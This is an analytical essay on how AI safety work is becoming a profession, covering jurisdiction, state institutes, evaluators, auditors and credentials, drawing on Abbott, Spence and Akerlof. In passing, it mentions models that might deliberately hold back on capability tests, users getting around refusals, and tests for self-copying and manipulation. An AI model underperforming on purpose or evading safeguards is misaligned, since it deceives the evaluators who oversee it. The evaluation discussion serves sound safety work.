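# The professionalization of AI safety: jurisdiction, occupational closure and credentials

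## What a profession is, and what AI safety workers do

AI safety is research, testing and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It began on web forums and in a few small nonprofits, and it developed without its own license, exam or professional register. By late 2026, people are also paid to do it in AI companies, universities, government institutes and firms that check AI systems for a fee. Practitioners disagree about where the field ends. Some limit it to preventing catastrophes, such as humans losing control of a powerful system, while others include harms such as fraud or biased decisions.

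Other occupations began with fairly open entry and later acquired schools, societies, exams and legal powers. Sociologists have studied that change for most of a century, and their vocabulary fits AI safety reasonably well.

### Professions and closure

A profession is an occupation that claims expert knowledge and has some recognized control over who may do its work and how. Chess grandmasters have expert knowledge, but they don't meet this definition because anyone may play chess without their permission. Physicians meet it because in most countries it is illegal to practice medicine without their qualifications.

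Professionalization is the process by which an occupation acquires training routes, associations, codes, credentials and legal recognition. In the textbook sequence, the work becomes a full-time job, followed by training schools, university departments, local and national associations, a code of ethics and state licensing laws. In practice, occupations skip steps or stall partway, and sociologists call the stalled ones semiprofessions. AI safety has full-time workers, training programs and university centers, which puts it somewhere in the first half of the sequence. The sociologist Andrew Abbott put more weight on jurisdiction, an occupation's recognized link to a kind of work, than on such sequences.

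Occupational closure means limiting entry to people who meet conditions set by law, employers or existing members. It can protect the public from quacks, but it can also produce shortages and let insiders charge more, and a single rule may well do all three.

A credential is any formal mark that people use to judge someone's fitness for work, such as a degree, a certificate, a register entry or a license. A friend's recommendation or an admired forum post doesn't count, though both have led to opportunities in AI safety.

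### Four kinds of entry rule

"Requiring qualifications" can mean at least four policies, though people often talk about it as one. The policies forbid different things, so they could have different effects on a self-taught programmer who is good at testing AI models for dangerous abilities but has no formal credential.

| Entry rule | Who sets it | What the programmer may not do | What the programmer may still do |
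|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's degree requirement | One employer | Take that employer's job | The same work for anyone else |
| Voluntary certification | A professional or commercial body | Claim the body's certificate | The work, for any client who doesn't insist on the certificate |
| Registration | Whoever keeps the register, sometimes under a statute | Claim to be on the register or, under some statutes, use a protected title | Usually the work, without the title |
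| License | The state, or a body with powers from the state | The work | Only tasks outside the license's scope |

Registered members usually have to follow a code of conduct, and the keeper of the register can strike off anyone who breaks it. A degree requirement can screen people when they enter the field but does little about their later conduct, because universities hardly ever revoke degrees.

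A voluntary certificate can close an occupation almost as tightly as a license if every buyer insists on it. British law reserves auditing and insolvency work for people with a qualification from a professional body, which amounts to a license for those tasks. Anyone may do other accountancy work, but most employers and clients ask for the qualification anyway, so a person without it struggles to find customers. Degree requirements can also close an occupation when there are few employers, and AI safety has few large ones.

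The accountancy example also shows that a government can require a license for one task and leave the rest of the occupation open. It could license the person who signs off a safety audit of an AI model without restricting who may do research on that model. People who argue about "licensing AI safety" tend not to distinguish between licensing a task and licensing the whole occupation.

### Four jobs

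Alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values and intentions. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to work out how it produces its outputs. The two specialties overlap enough in employers and training to be treated as one job here. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ many of these researchers, as do nonprofits such as Redwood Research and FAR.AI and some university groups. The field has shifted away from universities, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer. The average computer science PhD stipend is roughly a fifth of the median salary for OpenAI's technical staff. Many researchers also believe they need a company job to work on the best models, though some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

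A model evaluator designs and runs tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before and after their release, studies whether models can help with cyberattacks, conduct AI research by themselves, copy themselves to other computers or manipulate people. It publishes some of its testing software. Evaluators also work inside AI companies and at nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. All of them depend on the developer for early access to a model.

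A policy specialist in a state institute is employed by the government and works between the people who run the tests and the officials who make decisions. The job includes briefing ministers, negotiating with developers and helping to write technical standards. The AI Security Institute draws its policy, operations and strategy teams from the prime minister's office, the national security world, start-ups and large companies, while its technical staff of more than 100 come from industry, academic and nonprofit laboratories. Its US counterpart is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits, so some people can work with the center without joining the civil service.

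An outside assurance auditor works for a firm that sells AI assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The firm may be a specialist start-up or part of a large accountancy or consulting practice. Unlike an evaluator, who mostly wants to find out what a model can do, an auditor checks a system, or the company running it, against a written standard and produces a report that the client can show to customers or regulators. The client usually pays for the report, so the auditor has a reason to please the client, as in financial auditing. In 2025 the UK government proposed a consortium on professional standards for this job.

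People move between these jobs easily. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, and later became head of safety at the US government's center. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the British institute. These careers suggest that a reputation in one part of the field carries over to the others, at least for people near the top.

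### From forums to laboratories

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, in 2000. Many prominent researchers credit his writing about the risks of self-improving AI with bringing them into the field. The forum LessWrong became the place where many alignment researchers gathered and published, and the more selective AI Alignment Forum grew out of it. Existing members control who can publish on the Alignment Forum, a form of closure that requires no credential. According to Transformer, authors must first win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong, and the moderators do not accept a paid job in alignment as sufficient.

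A few established academics brought the subject to a wider audience. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip maximizer thought experiment, in which a machine pursues a trivial goal to disastrous lengths. In 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. Most academics dismissed the subject until quite recently. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that they saw it as "very fringe."

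Meanwhile, from the early 2010s, companies such as DeepMind offered people with these interests more resources and research time than a university could. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there. That seems to have changed from about 2022, when the companies began to restrict what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. This matters for professional status because control over how the work is done is half of the definition of a profession. A researcher whose communications department can block a paper has little of that control, despite having high pay and recognized expertise.

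Nonprofits offered more freedom, though they needed donors. Many of those donors have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and took up AI risk early. Its best-known funder in this area, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

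Similar donors pay for much of the training, including the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. The field is therefore already selective about newcomers, and a place in MATS may be becoming a credential, whether or not its organizers intend that.

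Universities have also become more receptive to AI safety, and students want to study it, but universities can't match the AI companies' equipment. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than any computer science department can spend.

### State institutes

Britain moved first, setting up a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 that it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. On November 2, 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, it launched the AI Safety Institute to make the taskforce permanent. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

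On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible, announced that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that "security" better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include bias or misinformation. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, in partnership with the interior ministry, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

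The United States created an AI Safety Institute within NIST soon after the British launch. The administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on June 3, 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing (NIST, 2025). On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His preferred term is "super intelligence", and the body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

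Both governments have therefore dropped "safety" from the name while keeping much of the testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign systems. It also tasks the center with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. An evaluator there may run much the same tests as one at a nonprofit, but elected politicians and their appointees decide which risks the center should study.

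By late 2026 the two bodies were in very different positions. The British one has moved closer to the center of power. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on July 22, broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. The AI Security Institute's government page now places it there. Its funding was £66 million a year as of June, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised another £120 million in October. But its leadership has changed. Leung gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, as announced in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In late November its directors were de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to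 Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

CAISSI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, and no permanent leader. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, the government hired a director in April and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

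It is also unclear who directs the staff. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there outright. Critics fear political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and attention.

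### The question about credentials

People have mostly entered AI safety by impressing someone already in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently picked members for a new team, told Transformer that choosing someone familiar is much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet. Hiring this way saves employers time, but it doesn't help capable strangers who have no friends in Berkeley or London. It also gives ministers and insurance companies no way to tell which self-described experts to believe.

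A formal credential might help with both problems. It might also shut out the self-taught people who built much of the field, or reward those who could afford the course. To tell whether credentials identify competent people, restrict entry, or do both, researchers need evidence on whether people with a credential do better work than similar people without it, and on who stops applying once employers or the law require one.

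## Theory: how an occupation gains control of a kind of work

A credential has little value until employers, courts or the public agree that its holders should do the work. Sociologists have several theories of how occupations win that agreement. Most of the older theories started from doctors and lawyers in private practice, who worked for clients. Most AI safety workers are employees, so the theories need some adjustment to fit them.

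### Traits, steps and monopolies

In the mid-twentieth century, sociologists mostly looked for the traits that separate professions from other occupations. Cox and Corrall (2013), in *Evolving academic library specialities*, give a typical list: a knowledge base, autonomy, an association, a code of ethics, and high pay and status. Those who drew up such lists were functionalists, who explained institutions by their usefulness to society. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, so it seemed sensible to let surgeons judge one another and to expect them, in return, to put patients first. The premise, according to Smyth in *What is a Profession?*, was that autonomous professions serve the public interest best.

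The list describes American doctors in 1950 fairly well. It doesn't explain how doctors got their autonomy, or why librarians, who have had schools and an association for over a century, never got as much. It also fits occupations outside Britain and the United States poorly, because they developed differently, often with more state involvement. AI safety would score poorly on it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) makes a similar point about AI developers in general, who have no long shared history, no common aims and no license that could be revoked. But a low score doesn't help predict what the occupation will do next.

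Wilensky (1964), in *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, compared the histories of eighteen occupations and found that the established professions had typically followed the textbook steps from full-time job to licensing law. Wilensky attributed newer occupations' departures from this order to ordinary struggles over power and status. The article's main conclusion was that very few occupations would ever gain the authority of law or medicine. Wilensky (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled being astonished at how many leaders of professional associations had read the 1964 article and asked for help with their own status.

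The list of steps describes what successful occupations did, but it doesn't show that the steps caused their success. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) compares the usual picture of professionalization to an escalator and says that "there is no escalator." An occupation can acquire exams, licenses and an ethics code and still lose its work when new knowledge changes the job or a neighboring occupation takes part of it. For example, AI safety practitioners could form a national association at the expected stage, and another group could still win the testing contracts.

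The sociologist Magali Larson argued in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) that a profession is a group that turns scarce knowledge into income and social standing by controlling a market. Customers find it hard to compare services such as legal advice, so the group standardizes the people who sell them through common training and exams, then persuades the state to keep everyone else out. This explains why occupations care so much about university degrees, a point that later work on credentials develops. But nearly every occupation would like a monopoly, and Larson's account explains less well why only some get one. It also fits best where there are many buyers and sellers, whereas AI safety has a handful of large employers and donors. The field's best-paid researchers also already earn a great deal without any legal barrier to entry.

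Eliot Freidson had criticized the dominance of doctors in 1970, but in *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001) he defended professional control as an alternative to markets and bureaucracies. The three differ, for example, in who decides whether a test of an AI model is good enough. In a market the customer decides, and in a bureaucracy the manager does. Under professionalism, other qualified testers decide, and they also control how newcomers train and enter the occupation. Freidson meant this as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model to compare with real jobs. It helps show what evaluators would gain from governing themselves, and what the public might lose if evaluators covered for each other. It is much less useful for working out how employees could get that control from managers who already have it.

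### Abbott's competing professions

Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) compares many professions across England, France and America and treats them as competitors for the same work. Earlier sociologists had usually studied one profession at a time. Early in the twentieth century, for example, American psychiatrists moved out of the mental hospitals and took over patients whom neurologists had been treating. The clergy helped to create social work, and social workers then dismissed them as amateurs. Lawyers and accountants fought over who could advise on the new income tax, and Abbott concludes that neither side won.

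In an earlier article, *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986), Abbott tried to measure this competition by counting lawyers' complaints about unqualified people doing legal work, in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. The American lawyers competed chiefly with corporations, and the English lawyers with the state. Abbott admits that complaints don't capture all of the competition. In 1892 the president of the English Law Society observed that London's merchants had practically abandoned the High Court for private arbitrators because the court was slow and expensive, but the loss of that work produced few complaints to count.

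Abbott divides expert work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, the expert collects facts about a problem, throws out the irrelevant ones and matches the rest to a category the profession recognizes. Treatment is the action the expert prescribes for that category. Inference is the reasoning that connects the two when the connection isn't obvious. A profession can easily lose work that needs almost no inference, because anyone with a checklist can go from the category to the action. Work that is all inference is also hard to defend, because experts who reason from scratch every time can't convince outsiders that they have a method.

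Abstract knowledge lets a profession keep its work and take over more. *The system of professions*, a review with the same title as Abbott's book, quotes his definition: "only professions expand their cognitive domain by using abstract knowledge to annex new areas." Psychiatrists could move from asylum patients to unhappy office workers and then to criminals because they had a general theory of mental disorder, which a skilled asylum attendant lacked. Wilensky's 1964 article makes the related point that knowledge that is too vague sounds like common sense to laypeople, while knowledge that is too specific is easy to program. "Make AI good for humanity" is probably too vague, and running a fixed list of test questions is easy to program. An evaluator who can explain when tests underestimate a model has knowledge between these extremes and can apply it to the next model.

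Occupations claim control of work in law, in public opinion and in the workplace. A legal claim may rest on a statute that reserves a task or a court ruling about who can perform it. A public claim depends on whom people think of when a problem comes up, and this changes slowly. Boundaries are less clear in the workplace, because colleagues take on each other's tasks regardless of title. From 1937 to 1944, the American Bar Association made national agreements with accountants, real estate agents, insurance agents and others about who would do what. Abbott set these agreements aside in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* because they had little to do with what people did at work.

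AI safety has very little legal jurisdiction. Its public claim is stronger, at least when journalists seek comment on AI catastrophes. Its jurisdiction in the workplace depends on the employer.

Occupations seldom win a contest outright. Abbott calls the result a settlement, and it can take several forms.

| Settlement | Older example | Possible equivalent in testing AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Doctors over surgery | No developer may release a model without an evaluator's approval |
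| Subordination | English solicitors over their managing clerks | Evaluators run tests that a developer's research managers choose and interpret |
| Division of labor | Lawyers and accountants over American income tax | Evaluators test the model, and security specialists test the computers that store it |
| Advisory control | Hospital chaplains over end-of-life care | Evaluators recommend a delay, and the developer decides |
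| Division by client | Public libraries for small businesses, market research firms for national retailers | State institutes test the largest developers' models, and commercial auditors serve companies that buy AI systems |

Subordinate occupations don't always remain subordinate. In 1939 England had about five managing clerks for every solicitor, by one estimate, and some clerks had sided with the state when it began taking legal work from solicitors. Advisory control is unstable too. An occupation can use it to take over the whole job later, or can be left with only an advisory role after losing the job. Abbott also describes an intellectual settlement, in which one occupation lets others practice but keeps control of the theory. AI safety researchers might reach this kind of settlement if they design the tests and accountants run them.

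According to the review, Abbott's theory gives no way to weigh the many factors involved, so a reader can use it to predict where occupations will compete but not which will win. Cox and Corrall suspect that its emphasis on competition reflects the 1980s and understates collaboration. That seems partly right for AI safety, where a biologist and a programmer may need each other to run a single test, though they could still compete later over authorship of the report and the budget.

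In his 2013 work on autism, Gil Eyal separates experts, the people whom others recognize as competent, from expertise, the whole arrangement that gets a task done, including instruments, concepts, institutions and often laypeople. Parents of autistic children worked with sympathetic psychologists and therapists on new ways to recognize and treat autism, and these spread without any one profession controlling them. Unlike Abbott's professions, which get stronger by keeping others out, such arrangements often get stronger by letting others in. This account suits AI safety, where a self-taught programmer can download a test, improve it and send it back. It explains less well who gets paid or who may legally sign official documents.

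### A dangerous-capability evaluation, step by step

Suppose a developer gives outside evaluators two weeks with an unreleased model to find out whether it could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

Evaluators start the diagnosis by collecting evidence, such as the model's answers about laboratory procedures and records of volunteers using it on harmless substitute tasks. They have to decide what is relevant. If the model refuses to answer, for instance, they need to know whether a determined user could get around the refusal. Then they classify the result. The biologists on the team may judge the answers, but large developers usually write their own thresholds for what counts as a dangerous capability. Outside evaluators may therefore do most of the diagnosis and still have to use the categories of the developer whose model they are evaluating.

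The inference is harder because a model that answers most of the questions correctly might still be of little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory. A poor result might mean that the model lacks the ability, that the evaluators prompted it badly, or that it held back. Machine-learning researchers are probably best placed to judge the prompting, while biologists know more about laboratory work. The conclusion depends on both kinds of knowledge, and neither group can easily check the other's part.

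The number of chances the decision-maker gets also matters. A doctor can often try one treatment, see that it fails and use the failure to rule out a disease. Abbott contrasts this with problems such as a battle, where the expert has to build the whole argument beforehand. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, so its position is closer to the doctor's. If it lets people download the model, it can't get the copies back.

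The treatment could be a delay, more safeguards, release to a few vetted customers or no change. Evaluators can recommend any of these, but under a voluntary agreement only the developer can order a delay. A government with the necessary legal powers could also order one, but then a minister or an official would be prescribing the treatment, perhaps on the evaluators' advice.

If a developer can ignore the evaluators' finding, the evaluators have advisory control at most. Patients can also ignore their doctors, but they mostly bear the consequences themselves, whereas other people may get hurt when a developer ignores its evaluators.

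The evaluators' main recourse is to go public, but the developer may have some control over that too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may ask to review findings before publication to protect sensitive information, and warns that strict terms could delay disclosures or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. It suggests agreeing on the terms in advance and protecting evaluators from legal liability for work within the agreed scope. These protections would help, since an evaluator who fears a lawsuit may test less or soften the conclusions, but they wouldn't oblige the developer to act on the report or invite the same evaluators back.

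Researchers without an agreement are in a weaker position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or take legal action. It recommends a safe harbor that would legally protect good-faith testing if auditors follow established best practices. That condition is reasonable, but it would give a good deal of power to whoever writes the best practices. A tester could be denied protection solely for using an unusual method.

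A law that banned developers from releasing a model without a signed evaluation would change the settlement more than any improvement in the tests. Evaluators would then control a step that developers couldn't skip, and they would attract more competitors.

### Who else wants the work

Each group of competitors tends to describe the problem in a way that makes its own skills essential.

Machine-learning researchers see the problem as one of what training has put into the model, and their preferred treatment is often more training. They have a strong workplace claim because they know how to get the best performance from a model. Many have also worked for the companies they would be judging. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that excluding everyone with past ties to a leading developer would probably be impractical and undesirable, which suggests that much of the available knowledge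 comes from inside those companies.

Security specialists imagine an attacker looking for the weakest point. They already sell penetration testing, in which a client pays them to break into its systems, and they see a dangerous-capability test as fairly similar. System-safety engineers, whose methods come from fields such as aviation, would say that testing the model alone is a mistake. They identify hazards and estimate risks across the whole system of machines, operators and rules. AI ethicists would ask who chose biological weapons as the subject, and whether anyone had tested the same model for discrimination.

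Auditors claim independence and a method for checking evidence against a standard, and the large accountancy firms are interested in the AI auditing market. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an accreditation program for auditors, with specialties that might include capability evaluation, alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In Abbott's terms this is an ambitious claim, because it would turn the work of several other occupations into branches of auditing.

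Lawyers have no particular skill at testing models, but they may not need it to influence release decisions. If a decision depends on a contract, a disclosure duty or the risk of a lawsuit, the developer's lawyers will take part in choosing the treatment, while the evaluators may not.

### Defining AI safety is a claim to the work

These competitors also disagree about what "AI safety" means, and the definition affects who gets invited to apply. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three conceptions. Under the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. The Engineering Conception counts work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

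Each conception favors a different group. The catastrophic one favors researchers who got their start on the Alignment Forum, and the engineering one favors engineers over philosophers and governance specialists. The broad one gives people who study bias, privacy and misinformation an equal claim to the name, and with it a claim to grants and seats at summits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge this, arguing that a discipline's boundaries affect whom the public and politicians treat as experts. They want both kinds of researcher in political discussions of AI safety.

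Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad conception of AI safety on two grounds. It explains why subjects as different as anomaly detection and the philosophy of power-seeking agents belong in one field, since both aim to reduce harm. They also think adopting it would reduce harm more effectively, because funders and officials would judge projects on their merits. Under the catastrophic conception, if two teams ran nearly the same experiment on a current model and only one added an argument about future systems, only that team would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. They want AI companies to stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams, and they want the two kinds of research to appear at the same conferences.

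The point about gatekeeping is convincing. The argument about harm is weaker, because it compares an ideal broad field, where everyone ranks projects by merit, with narrower fields that exclude good projects by definition. Real funders don't rank projects so well. In a broad field, they might put most of their money into harms that are easy to measure, and a specialist group could be worth having if nobody else will work on unlikely disasters. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, though they suspect that it doesn't deserve more than other work. Someone who thinks human extinction is a real possibility this century will disagree, and the choice of definition can't settle that disagreement.

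*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) is more critical of the focus on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably final outcome. Wang contrasts the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which counted discrimination as a safety problem, with SB 1047, a California bill, later vetoed by the governor, about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could pass under either document and fail under the other. Wang argues that terms like "catastrophic risk" can serve particular commercial and political interests and shut down a wider debate.

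Wang also calls AI safety a "boundary object", something different communities can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. This helps explain why the name spread so quickly. But Abbott's theory suggests that an occupation whose members can't define their work will have trouble telling a legislature what to reserve for them. The vagueness may suit everyone until licensing begins, because a license requires a written definition of the work.

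### Employers but no clients

In the textbook account, a professional applies general knowledge to particular cases, as a doctor does in treating a patient's cough or an accountant does in examining a company's accounts. Model evaluators and outside auditors do roughly the same. Policy specialists come close, since they help a minister with a particular problem. Alignment and interpretability researchers fit less well, because many of them have no client or case and work for an employer on a general question about how AI systems behave.

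The theory can still apply to professionals who work for an employer. Abbott points out that most American doctors were already salaried by the late 1990s, and they were still called professionals. But he also thought that organizations threatened professions more than machines did. Some work, such as designing a skyscraper, is too big for individuals or small partnerships. The organizations that can do it need a lot of capital, and outsiders often control them. AI companies fit this description well. Researchers who leave one keep their knowledge but lose access to its computers and unreleased models. Abbott was less worried about machines because they couldn't change or reproduce themselves as experts could. That part of the theory needs to be reconsidered now that software can write software.

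Wilensky surveyed 490 professors, lawyers and engineers and concluded that bureaucracy may damage the ideal of service more than it threatens autonomy. An AI safety researcher, for example, might choose experiments freely but gradually come to see the company's interest as the public's. The publication reviews at AI companies suggest that autonomy can suffer as well. Cox and Corrall also cite the sociologist Julia Evetts on "organizational professionalism", in which managers appeal to professional standards to discipline their staff. For example, a company that tells its safety team to "be professional" about a disagreement may mean that the team should keep quiet.

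In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) propose a regulated "AI Architect" who would certify a product much as a chartered engineer certifies a structure. The company would need this certification to use a "Trustworthy AI" stamp, and an architect who ignored professional obligations could face disciplinary or court action. An employee could then cite the rules when refusing an employer's demands. The proposal is short and is not supported by a trial or historical test. It would also do little if the company could sell the product without the stamp, or replace an architect who refused to certify it with one who would.

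Even a legally protected architect would be signing off particular products, work that Abbott's theory already covers. It is harder to see what an interpretability researcher would sign. In Abbott's theory, academic knowledge supplies professions with new methods and makes them look respectable. Researchers might play that role, as biochemists support medicine without treating anyone. On that reading, evaluators and auditors could become a profession while most alignment researchers remained scientists.

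## Theory: what a credential can show and whom it keeps out

If evaluators and auditors become a profession, they will probably want a credential. Economists and sociologists have four main explanations of what a credential does. It may come with training that makes people better at the work, or it may reveal ability they had before they enrolled. It may set a minimum standard in a market where buyers can't recognize bad work. Or it may protect the people who hold it from competition. One credential can do all of these at once, so its popularity with employers isn't evidence for any particular explanation.

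### Training and signaling

The simplest explanation for a credential's value is that the training behind it teaches useful skills. A course on model evaluation might teach a programmer to notice when a model did badly only because of a clumsy prompt. A license can encourage people to take such courses. Kleiner and Ham (2004), in *Regulating Occupations*, point out that people have more reason to pay for long training if they won't face cheap, low-quality competitors afterward. But graduates' success doesn't prove that a course works. MATS turns away most of its applicants, so its alumni would probably do well even if it taught them nothing.

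Signaling means showing a hidden ability by acquiring something that people without the ability find harder to get. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard model. An employer can't tell two groups of workers apart before hiring them. The less able workers produce 1 unit of value each, and the abler workers produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model. An amount of education y costs the less able workers y, counting time and effort as well as fees, and costs the abler workers only y/2.

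Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* of education is able, and pays such people 2 and everyone else 1. Less able workers won't bother with the education if 2 − y* is less than 1, which means y* must be more than 1. Abler workers will get it if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which means y* must be less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief turns out to be correct. In general, a signal separates the groups when

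cost to able people < pay premium < cost to everyone else.

Suppose a certificate in model evaluation raises a person's total earnings by $40,000. Good evaluators can prepare in their evenings, at a cost they would put at $15,000. Weak ones would need a year of study, at a cost of $60,000, so only the good ones will get it. If the certificate instead raised earnings by $100,000, the weak ones would get it too, and employers could no longer use it to tell the two groups apart. AI companies pay enough to make this a real risk for any course that people can finish by persisting, though it is less of one for an exam that weak candidates keep failing.

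A harder requirement doesn't necessarily sort people better. In Spence's model, raising the education requirement y* from 1.1 to 1.9 leaves the sorting unchanged but increases the abler workers' education costs. If the two groups are equal in size, everyone would earn 1.5 without the signal. With it, the less able earn 1 and the abler workers keep less than 1.5 after education costs, so both groups are worse off. Spence accepts that society may still benefit from putting the right people in the right jobs. That benefit could be large in AI safety, where a bad evaluator might help to release a dangerous model, but it wouldn't justify a requirement higher than the sorting needs.

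Education also comes in fixed amounts. If workers in the model can get only 1 unit or 3, neither amount works as a signal of ability, because 1 unit is too easy to deter the less able and 3 units are too demanding for anyone to pursue. An occupation that offered only a weekend course and a five-year PhD could have this problem.

Spence also shows how a useless requirement can survive. Suppose an employer thinks that people without a degree are all less able, and that people with one are the usual mix of more and less able. If getting the degree takes little enough money and effort, everyone gets it. The employer then never hires anyone without a degree and never discovers the mistake. Employers could likewise demand 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from equally able women, and their experience would confirm both rules. An AI safety employer who expected more published papers from applicants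 in Lagos than from applicants in Berkeley might never find a reason to stop.

### Minimum standards

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, who won't pay 1 for it. Lowering the price drives away the best of the remaining cars, which again leaves the average car worth less to buyers than the price, so no car sells at any price.

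The same could happen, to a lesser extent, in AI assurance. A careful audit takes longer than a sloppy one, and a careful firm can't charge extra if clients can't tell the reports apart. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names, licenses and diplomas among the institutions that reduce the problem. The reputation of a well-known evaluator such as METR already works rather like a brand. Akerlof also warns that these institutions can concentrate power, with bad effects of their own.

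The economist Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) finds that a legal minimum on quality can leave society better off in some of these markets, but that the minimum is likely to be too high if the profession sets it. Part of his argument depends on what the best suppliers could earn elsewhere. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, finds that some of Leland's conclusions fail if the people who would do the best work have the least to gain from leaving. AI safety has people of both sorts. A good commercial auditor could probably earn more at an AI company, while some nonprofit researchers stay for the cause and would be unlikely to leave over low pay.

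Voluntary certification may make licensing unnecessary. An encyclopedia article on FindLaw argues that the need to identify qualified people can't by itself justify licensing, because certification also identifies them. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland granted that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing helps.

That argument works best when the buyer is the one harmed by a bad purchase. A developer buying an audit may prefer a lenient one, and the people a dangerous model would hurt aren't buying anything. Giving the developer better information won't protect them. This seems a stronger reason than clients' ignorance for a legal minimum in AI auditing, though it supports a license only for audits that other people's safety depends on.

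### Closure

Sociologists who follow Max Weber treat entry rules as part of a struggle over good jobs. *Symbolic closure* (Tholen, 2016) traces this idea from Weber's work, in which groups try to monopolize opportunities by treating some trait of outsiders as inferior. Almost any trait will do, including language, religion or the lack of a diploma. Weber thought educational certificates had taken over the role that proof of noble ancestry once played.

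In the 1970s, Frank Parkin distinguished exclusion, in which a group shuts out people below it, from usurpation, in which it tries to take a share of what people above it have. An occupation can do both. AI evaluators might demand the right to delay a release, which their managers now control, while refusing to work with anyone who lacks a degree.

Randall Collins made the harshest case against credentials in *The Credential Society* (1979). As Tholen summarizes it, Collins argued that American managers and professionals learn most of their skills on the job and that schooling adds little. Educated people write the job requirements and favor applicants who share their vocabulary and culture. This lets them create sinecures, protected positions that pay well regardless of skill. As more people get degrees, employers ask for higher ones, which Collins called credential inflation.

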